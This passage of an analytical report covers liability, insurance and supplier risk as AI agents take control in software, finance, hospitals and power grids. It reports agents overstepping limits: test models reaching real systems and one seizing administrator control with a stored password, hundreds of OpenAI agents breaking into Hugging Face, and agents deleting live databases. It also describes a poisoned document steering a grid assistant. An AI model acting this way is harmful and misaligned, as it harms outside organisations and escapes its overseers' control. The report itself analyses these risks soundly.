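The property manager isn't a manufacturer, so the directive wouldn't normally apply to it. That could change if it substantially modified the agent.

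EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a draft in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, the neighbour generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. But judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the neighbour may have a claim against the state for the delay.

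### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to disclose its legal risks before it sold shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, has 93 pages of risk factors, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. One of these risks is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

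Anthropic says it could face claims for negligence, defective products or failure to warn over harm from autonomous agents (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). The company adds that the law hasn't settled whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much it has to pay.

In a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic warned that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over agents' actions, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic was also unsure when an agent's action legally binds the organisation that deployed it. If the property manager's agent ordered a €5,000 repair that nobody wanted, the manager and the plumber could both have a reasonable case.

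The warnings show that a leading developer isn't relying on its contracts to make its customers bear losses. Companies list unlikely risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings don't show that large claims are coming.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has suggested that developers or users who instruct an agent would be liable for what it does. But he asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result that nobody foresaw, Free Press Journal reports.

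When a developer runs its own agent, there is no customer to share the blame. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models reached real computer systems during security tests in which it was both developer and operator, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Almazora, one model found a stored password and took administrator control of another organisation's system.

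### California's case against OpenAI

OpenAI was in the same position when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on November 16, 2026. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

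OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, so the dispute is over whether its safeguards and public statements broke the law. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is pending, and the allegations are unproven.

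California is suing OpenAI under its law against unfair business practices and also claims that the company is a public nuisance. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, plus any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both entities, the penalties could reach $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than these penalties.

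Even if California won on every claim, much of the law on agents would remain unsettled. The case concerns a developer's own tests and safety statements, so it wouldn't decide who pays when a customer gives a properly tested agent too much access.

### Why one shared model worries insurers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing €100,000 in any year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing €10 million in total. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will almost always be between 70 and 130, so the insurer can set a price with confidence.

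Now suppose all 10,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a faulty update that hits every customer. If the chance of such an update is 1% a year, the average annual cost is still €10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one, so it has to hold far more capital or buy expensive reinsurance. A few years without claims also give it little evidence about whether the 1% estimate is right, especially if the developer replaces the model every few months.

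In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. An AI agent's errors could be harder to add up than the effects of an ordinary software failure like this one, because they may look like unrelated accidents until someone traces them to one model.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault that caused thousands of losses at once. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's insurance had already not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

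### Exclusions and conditional cover

Many older policies don't mention AI, so a business may be covered for an agent's mistake even though neither it nor its insurer planned for that. Insurers have started to remove this unplanned cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, began offering optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI.

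An American property manager with that exclusion might have no cover for a burst pipe. The manager could argue that frost caused the damage, but US courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly. The exclusion wouldn't apply if a conventional thermostat had failed instead.

The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them, so these requests don't show how many customers have lost cover.

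Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and pays if a model performs worse than an agreed standard. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that covers legal claims when an AI tool underperforms. Armilla tests the tool first. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to an audit against its own safety standard for agents.

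Insurance tied to a performance threshold can leave a large gap in coverage. If an agent handles 95% of requests correctly in testing and the insurer accepts that level, a fall to 85% might trigger a payout, but a single disastrous error might not if the agent still gets 95% right. A business that wants cover for rare accidents should check whether its policy includes individual errors or only a general decline.

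Conditional cover could still improve safety. An insurer that has to pay for a flood from frozen pipes has good reason to require a minimum temperature that the agent can't override. But a model update can make the insurer's tests out of date, just as it can make a bank's review of a vendor out of date.

### Does unclear liability slow delegation?

Uncertainty about liability can make an organisation slower to hand control to AI agents if it fears it will have to pay for the harm they cause. Banks restrict customers' outside agents partly for this reason, and doctors face similar uncertainty over malpractice. However, banks also struggle to identify agents and hospitals struggle to connect them, so neither example shows how much liability alone slows adoption.

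When outsiders bear most of the loss, a company can profit from an agent that does more harm than good. Suppose an agent saves a property manager €5 per repair request but causes €100,000 of damage once in every 10,000 requests, an average of €10 per request. A manager that had to pay for all the damage would lose money and stop using the agent. If victims could prove only a fifth of the damage, the manager would pay an average of €2 per request and still gain €3, while outsiders would lose €8.

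Unclear liability could slow or speed delegation, depending on the job. It is more likely to slow delegation when the victim is a known customer with a large loss and a good lawyer, and to speed it when the harm is spread across many people or is hard to trace to an agent. The second effect is more worrying because it encourages organisations to use agents where the agents can do the most uncompensated harm.

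### Strict liability for deployers

Strict liability would make the property manager pay for the damage even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The neighbour and the bakery wouldn't have to investigate a language model or prove what a careful manager would have done. The manager profits from the agent and decides what the agent may control, so strict liability would give the manager a reason to delegate only when the savings exceed the likely harm.

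Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability will deter deployers from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure their exposure. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, so they have an interest in arguing that existing arrangements are inadequate. Their objection is still serious for small businesses, which can't inspect the model and may recover only a year's fees from the vendor.

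Liability should deter some uses of agents. An agent that causes €10 of damage to save €5 shouldn't be in use, and a deployer can often reduce its exposure cheaply by limiting what the agent may do. The greater problem is that a small company without insurance may go bankrupt before it has paid its victims. Many countries address this for cars by requiring liability insurance. A similar requirement for agents would work only if insurers would sell the cover, and a government might have to take on the largest losses from a model that many companies use.

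## Can agents gain control of a hospital or a grid through its software?

An organisation can ban AI agents and still depend on them, because its suppliers may use agents to write, release or repair the software it runs. A supplier's agent has operational control over a customer's systems if it can change them without approval from anyone at either organisation. Hospitals are more exposed to such changes than grid control rooms, where US rules require grid companies to test security updates for important systems.

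There is no confirmed public case of an agent disrupting a hospital or a grid through its software. On a smaller scale, an agent deleted PocketOS's database and disrupted the car rental firms that use the company's software.

### How a supplier's agent could delay a blood test

Suppose a hospital forbids AI from making any treatment decisions. The company that supplies its laboratory software asks an agent to make the program faster. The agent rewrites the code that sends blood test results to doctors, but the new version puts urgent results in the same queue as routine ones. The hospital's computers install the update overnight. The next afternoon, a doctor learns forty minutes late that a patient's potassium is dangerously high.

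| Step | Who could notice and refuse | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the update | An engineer at the supplier | The agent produces more code than the engineer can read closely |
| The supplier releases it | The supplier's testers | Their tests measure speed but don't simulate a busy afternoon |
| The hospital installs it | The hospital's IT staff | Installation is automatic, or they have nowhere to test it |
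| Urgent results arrive late | Doctors and laboratory staff | It looks like an ordinary delay |

An agent can change a live hospital system despite the hospital's ban if it can release a software update on its own and the hospital installs the update automatically. If an engineer reads the update and decides to release it, the agent has only drafted it.

Some suppliers already let agents act on live systems. Microsoft's incident-response agent covers thousands of the company's own services, and Amazon's Kiro deleted a live system at a cloud provider that many organisations rely on. Certification gives some protection, because the maker of a medical device must assess significant changes to it. But hospitals also need email, scheduling and security software, which usually doesn't count as a medical device.

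### How far the CrowdStrike update reached

The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 is the best evidence of how far one supplier's mistake can reach, though no AI agent caused it. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's engineers wrote the faulty content, which was separate from the AI in its product.

CrowdStrike's program runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On July 19 the company sent it new patterns to look for. One of them required the program to check a 21st piece of information, but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. The mismatch had existed since February. It stayed hidden because earlier patterns accepted any value for the 21st item, and CrowdStrike's checking software was wrongly written as though the program supplied that item.

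Customers had less control over updates than they might have thought. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could keep the main program one or two versions behind the latest. That setting didn't apply to new patterns, so computers could still crash at a hospital that delayed updates.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Withdrawing the update didn't repair them, so staff had to fix each one by hand.

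Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to see which hospital services stopped responding during the outage. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, all of which used Epic's record system. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly supported patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

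One type of connection to patient records failed about six times a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 times on the day itself, so coincidence is unlikely. Scans from outside can't show whether staff worked around the problem or whether any patient was harmed.

The CrowdStrike outage also left some financial institutions unable to serve their clients, according to *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates* (2024), a post by GAO, the US government's audit office. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that Delta cancelled over 5,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. It adds that 298 of the Fortune 500 companies used CrowdStrike, which helps explain how a small share of the world's computers could cause so much disruption.

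Fortune (2024) reported that Southwest and Alaska Airlines didn't use CrowdStrike and had relatively few cancellations. Airlines that use different suppliers are less likely to all fail on the same day. Any one of them can still fail, as Southwest did in 2022 when it cancelled almost 17,000 flights.

An agent with permission to send out the same kind of update could have reached the same computers. The crash is not evidence of how often an agent would make such a mistake.

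### When there is no update to refuse

Change Healthcare passes claims, payments and other messages between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*. On February 21, 2024, criminals disabled much of its system with ransomware, and payments stopped across the country.

The American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals in March. Of these, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported an effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers' approval for treatment. These percentages may be too high, because the association represents hospitals, which were short of money and had reason to stress the damage.

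AI agents had no reported role in this outage, and a hospital could have refused every software update and still lost its payments. The only real protection was a second company ready to take over. Two thirds of the hospitals said switching companies was difficult or very difficult, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs (2024). If a company like Change Healthcare let an agent decide which claims to hold back, one error could delay payments to thousands of hospitals that never agreed to use it.

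A supplier can also contribute to physical harm without controlling any equipment. In November 2026, an outage took down Microsoft's email and other office services for about a day. At a German theme park, an automatic system put too much chlorine into a hotel pool, and the warning didn't arrive because the alarm relied on email. Fifteen guests were hurt, according to a German news report cited in *Microsoft’s Mega Outage Reportedly Caused 15 Hotel Guests to Be Poisoned* (Wilkins, 2026).

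### AI's part in the outages of November 2026

Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents hadn't caused the outage (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

AI had a clearer role in an outage at the US National Security Agency (NSA) a few days later. AI had helped find security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to fix them. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some of the NSA's systems didn't restart properly after the fixes.

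Banks may have had the same problem. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed botched patches for that week's bank outages. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports a similar explanation from the bank's chief executive. However, *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reviews nine outages and finds explicit reports of security patching only at the NSA. Hochstein wrote before the chief executive spoke, but JPMorgan had mentioned only a software bug. The link to AI is therefore well supported for the NSA but less certain for the banks.

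In the NSA's case, AI found flaws and people installed the fixes, so AI had leverage without operational control. That could change as the number of fixes grows. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 staff, to fix flaws that one Anthropic model had exposed. An organisation with that much work has a strong reason to let agents install the fixes too.

Some people who approve fixes may already have little real control. One software executive told Forlini that the approver sees a recommendation but not the systems it will affect.

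### Is the right to override real control?

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It warns that an operator's authority over an AI may be only nominal during an incident.

In one example, a grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that seems to follow procedure. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. The operator has the final say, but the attacker's false information largely determines the outcome.

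The same reasoning applies to updates. A hospital's right to refuse one is of little use if the supplier doesn't explain what has changed and the hospital can't test it. Thapa and colleagues add that it can be unclear who is responsible for approving an update, and that a digital signature proves where software came from but not that it will behave safely. CrowdStrike's faulty update did come from CrowdStrike, so checking its origin wouldn't have helped.

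The review is less conclusive about how AI failures spread. It describes several plausible routes, such as many operators sharing one model, or automatic systems passing on an error faster than people can investigate it. But only 23 of its sources covered this, compared with 157 on new methods of attack and defence, and Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that "empirical evidence remains sparse". The CrowdStrike crash shows that a shared update channel can spread a failure widely, but it involved conventional software.

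### What can stop a bad update

The CrowdStrike crash had little effect on the US power grid. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) reports that no electric utility suffered a physical impact and few had IT problems. Five regional grid operators told Public Power Current or announced publicly that they were operating normally. A sixth, ISO New England, said the crash had affected some internal systems but not the reliability of its power supply.

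Testing may be part of the reason, since NERC's standards require grid companies to have a process for testing new security patterns for their more important systems. In Energy Central's *Did NERC CIP compliance protect utilities from the CrowdStrike update?*, the consultant Tom Alrich argues that utilities escaped because they didn't allow automatic updates. That is plausible, but he doesn't say how many control rooms used CrowdStrike. He also points to backup control centres, which would help less if they installed the same faulty update at the same time.

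Network separation blocks automatic updates from outside, especially if the control network only sends data out, as security agencies prefer. But staff still have to bring in updates eventually. The NSA's outage affected a classified network, and such networks are normally separate from the internet.

Staged rollouts limit how many customers a fault can reach. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small group first and lets customers choose when to install them. If only 1% of the affected computers had received the July update before CrowdStrike noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staged rollouts are less useful against delayed or subtle faults. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months, and a late blood test wouldn't show up in a supplier's crash reports.

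Hospitals can go back to paper when their computers fail, but Tully and colleagues note that they often prepare poorly for this and that medical errors become more likely when it happens. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike crash, reports that hospitals work this way for more than 24 days on average after a successful cyberattack.

Contracts can require suppliers to disclose AI features and let customers turn them off. Such clauses wouldn't cover ordinary code written by an agent, such as the faulty laboratory update. A more useful contract would require human approval of every release and let the customer delay any update. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get those terms from Microsoft or Epic.

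Delaying security fixes is also risky. Attackers use AI to study the fixes and work out how to exploit the flaws they repair, according to a Google report described by Grantham-Philips and colleagues. A hospital that waits two weeks to install a fix may avoid a crash but leave itself open to ransomware.

### How much this should change a ranking

Any control agents gain through a sector's software suppliers shouldn't change the order in which sectors are likely to give them direct control. A hospital that installs Microsoft's updates hasn't decided to trust an agent with its patients. If installing updates counted as giving agents control, almost every sector would rank equally with the software industry, because they all buy from the same few companies.

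Control gained through software should make more difference to a ranking of sectors by possible harm. Hospitals belong higher on that list, despite their cautious policies, because they depend heavily on a few suppliers and cope badly without computers. Home batteries and car chargers should also move up, since their owners have no IT department to test the manufacturer's updates. Switching operations on the high-voltage grid should barely move in the ranking as long as utilities test updates and keep control networks separate.

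That could change if utilities move more of their control software to the cloud. Stolworthy and colleagues warn that cloud systems make it possible to push software to many organisations at once, and a utility that lets its supplier update a control system remotely may lose the chance to test updates first.

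## In what order will the sectors hand over control?

Software teams will probably hand over control first and high-voltage control rooms last. The other three sectors have no single place in the order because each may hand over some jobs much earlier than others. A hospital may let an agent send bills years before it lets one order drugs on a ward, and a bank may accept capped card payments made by an agent long before it accepts transfers made by one. Ranking the same jobs by possible harm gives a very different order, although releasing software is near the top of both rankings.

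### Twelve functions compared

In this table, a bottleneck rated "low" typically adds weeks, "medium" adds months and "high" adds a year or more. These are rough judgements based on how organisations have behaved so far.

| Function | Procurement | Liability | Certification | Integration | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing code to users | Low | Low | Low | Low | Usually | Rollback takes minutes, and no regulator approves ordinary software |
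| Fixing faults in live online services | Low | Low | Low | Low | Not always | A team can start with a free trial, but an agent can delete data |
| Trading from a capped account | Low | Low | Low | Low | No, but the cap limits the loss | Brokers already check every order, and customers accept the risk |
| Card payments under a spending cap | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Often | Refunds exist, but shops and card issuers must adopt new tokens |
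| Transfers from a bank account | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Rarely | Banks often can't identify outside agents, and it isn't clear who bears a loss |
| Freight quotes and bookings | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Usually | Agents can work from emails, but crash victims can sue over the choice of haulier |
| Driving lorries on public roads | High | Medium | High | High | No | Companies need special vehicles and permission from each state |
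| Hospital billing and scheduling | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Usually | US law doesn't treat administrative software as a medical device |
| Renewing routine prescriptions | Low | High | High | Medium | Sometimes | Patients can pay directly, but Utah had to suspend its own rules |
| Ordering drugs on a ward | High | High | High | High | Rarely | Committees, the record-system supplier and probably a regulator must agree |
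| Controlling home batteries and car chargers | Low | Low | Low | Low | Usually | The devices are online and usually need no certified operator |
| Switching high-voltage lines | High | High | High | High | No | A wrong switch can black out a city or kill a worker |

Certification best separates the functions that have handed over some control from those that mostly haven't. In all seven functions rated low for certification, agents or simpler programs already act without case-by-case approval somewhere. The four rated high have at most a pilot or a few dozen vehicles. This doesn't prove that certification causes the delay, because regulators tend to require it where mistakes are hard to undo. Hard-to-undo mistakes don't always mean delay, though. Trading losses can't be recovered, but customers can limit them in advance, and brokers let agents in quickly.

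### How the bottlenecks combine

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because the durations of two steps add up only if an organisation takes them one after the other. If it takes them at the same time, it waits only for the slower one.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to renew its outpatients' routine prescriptions. The durations here are invented. The hospital spends 9 months choosing and buying the agent. Three steps then run in parallel: connecting the agent to patient records (12 months), settling liability with the insurer and vendor (4 months), and getting the agent certified (18 months). A supervised trial takes another 6 months.

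total = 9 + longest of (12, 4, 18) + 6 = 33 months

| Change | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer settles liability at once | 9 + 18 + 6 | 33 months |
| The vendor halves the integration time | 9 + 18 + 6 | 33 months |
| The regulator waives certification | 9 + 12 + 6 | 27 months |
| The hospital buys the agent at once | 0 + 18 + 6 | 24 months |

Settling liability immediately saves no time, because the hospital still has to wait for certification. Waiving the 18-month certification saves only 6 months, because the hospital still has to wait for integration.

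Switching to a better model can cause a delay. If the developer replaces the model in month 20 and certification has to start again, certification finishes in month 38 and the total rises to 44 months. A change plan agreed with the regulator in advance could avoid this delay.

Removing bottlenecks changed little for the American eye test for diabetes. The test was certified and liability for it was clear, but clinics made little use of it, probably because they earned too little from it.

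### What earlier technology suggests

Money also mattered for electronic patient records, which US hospitals were slow to adopt until the government paid for them. Governments had used such records since the 1960s, but doctors' reluctance, high costs and a lack of incentives slowed adoption in the 1990s, according to *Impact of Electronic Health Record Use on Cognitive Load and Burnout*. In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of giving every American an electronic record within ten years, as *From Internet to Artificial Intelligence (Al) Bots* recounts. Four years later, only 9% of hospitals had a basic system, according to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*.

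Congress approved subsidies in February 2009, and doctors who didn't take part faced cuts in their Medicare and Medicaid payments from 2015 (*Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* gives both dates). The share of hospitals with a basic system rose from 12% in 2009 to 28% in 2011 and 59% in 2013. The official figure for 2014 is 97%, but part of that jump may come from the office's switch from counting basic systems to counting certified ones.

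Hospitals that couldn't get the money show how much of the rise was due to the subsidy. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a comparison of 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones. The yearly adoption rate rose from 3.2% to 14.2% among eligible hospitals and from 0.1% to 3.3% among the others. If both groups would otherwise have sped up equally, the subsidy added about 8 percentage points a year:

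(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8

The two groups weren't fully alike, because the money went to acute care hospitals. The money also did more to increase adoption than to encourage good use. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* cites research showing that the policy failed to spread advanced functions such as computerised ordering, which an agent would need to order drugs on a ward.

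Stock exchanges also took decades to automate, even though the technology worked. Toronto introduced the first electronic system for matching share orders in 1977 but used it only for rarely traded shares. Trading there didn't become fully electronic for another 20 years (Gorham, 2011, *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading*). Tokyo adapted the system in 1982 but had clerks match the orders by hand, which preserved their jobs.

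The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began electronic trading in 1976 with orders of 100 shares. It introduced automatic execution in 2000 for orders of up to 1,099 shares, then raised the limit to a million shares between October 2006 and January 2007, as Hendershott and Moulton (2007) report in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*. Traders switched to automatic execution almost at once. In the first 109 stocks to change, the proportion of trades executed automatically rose from 29% to 91%, according to Investment Executive.

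The NYSE's early figures also showed a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. But Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 NYSE stocks with similar ones on Nasdaq and found that trading costs had risen. That is a reason to be cautious about the first results companies publish for their own agents.

Gorham blames the long delay on the exchanges' owners. Brokers owned most exchanges and earned commission on the trading floor, so they didn't want a machine to replace them. New exchanges had no floor traders to protect. Germany's electronic exchange, DTB, began trading the most popular contract of its London rival, LIFFE, in 1990, and had taken almost all of that business by the end of 1998. The NYSE changed partly under pressure from its regulator. New rules protected an exchange's best price only if traders could get it on a fast, automated market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE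 Wins Approval for Wider Use of Automated Trading Systems*.

The four bottlenecks would have predicted Toronto's case poorly, because it had a working system and was free to use it for more shares. A forecast for AI agents should therefore also consider who would lose income. A clinic may lose the fee for a visit if an agent renews the prescription, whereas a freight broker keeps the savings from faster quotes. This is a reason to expect the handover of prescribing to come later than its ratings alone suggest.

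Agents could still spread much faster than electronic patient records did. Hospitals had to replace paper to adopt those records, but agents could use the systems already in place. Over 99% of hospitals had a certified record system by 2024, according to *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026).

### Will better AI overwhelm the bottlenecks?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel argues that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics because computers can check the answers, and that AI research is similar because laboratories can measure whether a change improves a model. AI that automates this research could then improve quickly at everything else.

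In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. Forecasters also disagree about how fast it will improve. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published, Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

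Even if Patel is right about what AI will be able to do, hospitals and utilities would still have to decide to give it control. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says that many AI chief executives believe superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles. Some evidence supports a weaker version of that view. C.H. Robinson's agents read ordinary emails, which avoids an integration problem that had lasted for years. Better models could also draft contracts and certification documents.

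Some steps take time however capable the model is. In the hospital example, suppose AI cuts integration to 2 months and does all the certification paperwork instantly, but the regulator still requires 12 months of patient data. The total is then 9 + 12 + 6 = 27 months, only 6 fewer than before.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will matter more. They treat the obstacles as changeable, asking, for example, what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safety-critical uses of AI lag decades behind the inventions.

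The best evidence for their side comes from software, where the formal barriers are lowest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the paper found more new apps but no increase in total use. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, companies would therefore shift the mix towards AI by only about 2.5%, because people still do the parts that AI doesn't. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists some of those parts, including product decisions, compliance and release processes.

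However, a company can choose to remove a human step. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review decline after it demanded twice the output. Companies seem to cut human steps fastest when no outside authority requires them.

Competition may also push sectors to hand over control. It explains well why Germany's electronic exchange won, and it probably explains why Robinhood opened accounts to agents two months after Public.com did. It matters less in electricity, where most customers can't choose another grid. Staff shortages are a weaker explanation. The AI eye test lets clinics check patients without a specialist, but that alone didn't make it popular. Employers also need staff to test and supervise an agent, so a shortage can slow adoption as well as encourage it.

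Companies and regulators can take back control after an accident. Amazon began requiring a second person's review after the Kiro outage, and US banks restricted their own agents after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In 2023 California suspended the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner, General Motors, later closed the taxi business, but a rival, Waymo, kept operating. Automated trading also continued after Knight Capital's losses. Accidents seem more likely to bring tighter limits or ruin one company than to end a use of automation, though if a prescribing agent caused a death early on, it could set back every similar pilot.

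This evidence supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of hospitals and high-voltage grids, where outsiders control the slowest steps. Capability and competition matter more in software, freight paperwork and small payments.

### The order by date

For this ranking, a function counts as handed over once three large organisations in one country let AI agents do it in ordinary business without approving each action. Three is arbitrary, but it excludes a lone pilot or one unusually keen company. Software counts as an AI agent if it chooses its own steps, which includes driving software but excludes most of today's battery-bidding programs.

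High confidence means about an 85% chance that the function ends up within two places of its rank. Medium means about 65% and low about 50%.

| Place | Function | Expected date | Confidence | What would overturn this by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixing faults in live online services | By early 2027, if not already | High | Large cloud companies go back to approving every repair |
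| 2 | Releasing code to users | 2027 | Medium | Nearly all large software companies still require a person to approve each release |
| 3 | Trading from a capped account | 2027 | High | Regulators restrict it, or no third large broker offers it |
| 4 | Freight quotes and bookings | 2027 | High | C.H. Robinson's large rivals still have staff approve each quote |
| 5 | Card payments under a spending cap | 2027 | Medium | Most card issuers still make customers approve every purchase |
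| 6 | Hospital billing and scheduling | 2027–28 | Medium | Hospitals still use agents only for drafts |
| 7 | Controlling home batteries and car chargers | 2028 | Low | Agents already run three large fleets, or grid operators ban them |
| 8 | Driving lorries on public roads | 2028 | Medium | Aurora still has fewer than 100 lorries, or Texas suspends driverless freight |
| 9 | Transfers from a bank account | 2029 | Low | Three major banks let outside agents send money |
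| 10 | Renewing routine prescriptions | 2029–30 | Low | Several states allow it outside pilots, or Utah ends its pilot over patient harm |
| 11 | Ordering drugs on a ward | 2030s | Medium | The FDA authorises an agent to order a wide range of drugs by itself |
| 12 | Switching high-voltage lines | 2030s | High | A major grid company lets an agent switch live lines without approval |

The first five places are close together, and one announcement could change their order. The last two are much more certain. If Patel is right about the speed of progress, both of those sectors could hand over control in the late 2020s, but they would probably still come last because their regulators and operators would need the most evidence.

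### The order by consequential leverage

Consequential leverage depends on how many outsiders one fault could harm before anyone stopped it, how severe the harm could be, and whether anyone could undo it. This ranking assumes that agents already control each function, and it uses the same confidence levels.

| Place | Function | What one fault could do to outsiders | Confidence | What would overturn this by the end of 2027 |
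|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switching high-voltage lines | Black out millions of homes | High | Large trials show that independent checks block nearly every unsafe switch |
| 2 | Releasing code to users | Disrupt thousands of organisations at once, including hospitals | High | Major suppliers stage every update, and a bad one reaches few customers |
| 3 | Controlling home batteries and car chargers | Cause a sudden swing as large as a power station's output | Medium | Grid operators limit how fast all fleets together can change output |
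| 4 | Fixing faults in live online services | Cut off a cloud service's customers or erase their data | Medium | Cloud companies delay every deletion and keep separate backups |
| 5 | Ordering drugs on a ward | Injure or kill patients at every hospital that uses the agent | Medium | Trials show that separate pharmacy checks catch nearly all dangerous orders |
| 6 | Renewing routine prescriptions | Miss the same danger in thousands of patients | Medium | Health data show no more harm than ordinary renewals cause |
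| 7 | Driving lorries on public roads | Cause fatal crashes | Medium | One software fault causes crashes across a whole fleet |
| 8 | Transfers from a bank account | Empty customers' accounts | Medium | Banks delay agents' transfers and guarantee refunds |
| 9 | Hospital billing and scheduling | Delay care for many patients | Low | A scheduling fault delays urgent treatment at many hospitals |
| 10 | Freight quotes and bookings | Delay goods or choose unsafe hauliers | Medium | A fault at a large broker causes shortages of food or medicine |
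| 11 | Card payments under a spending cap | Cause small losses, often refundable | High | Issuers allow much higher caps |
| 12 | Trading from a capped account | Mostly lose the account holder's own money | Medium | Many agents sell the same shares at once and move the market |

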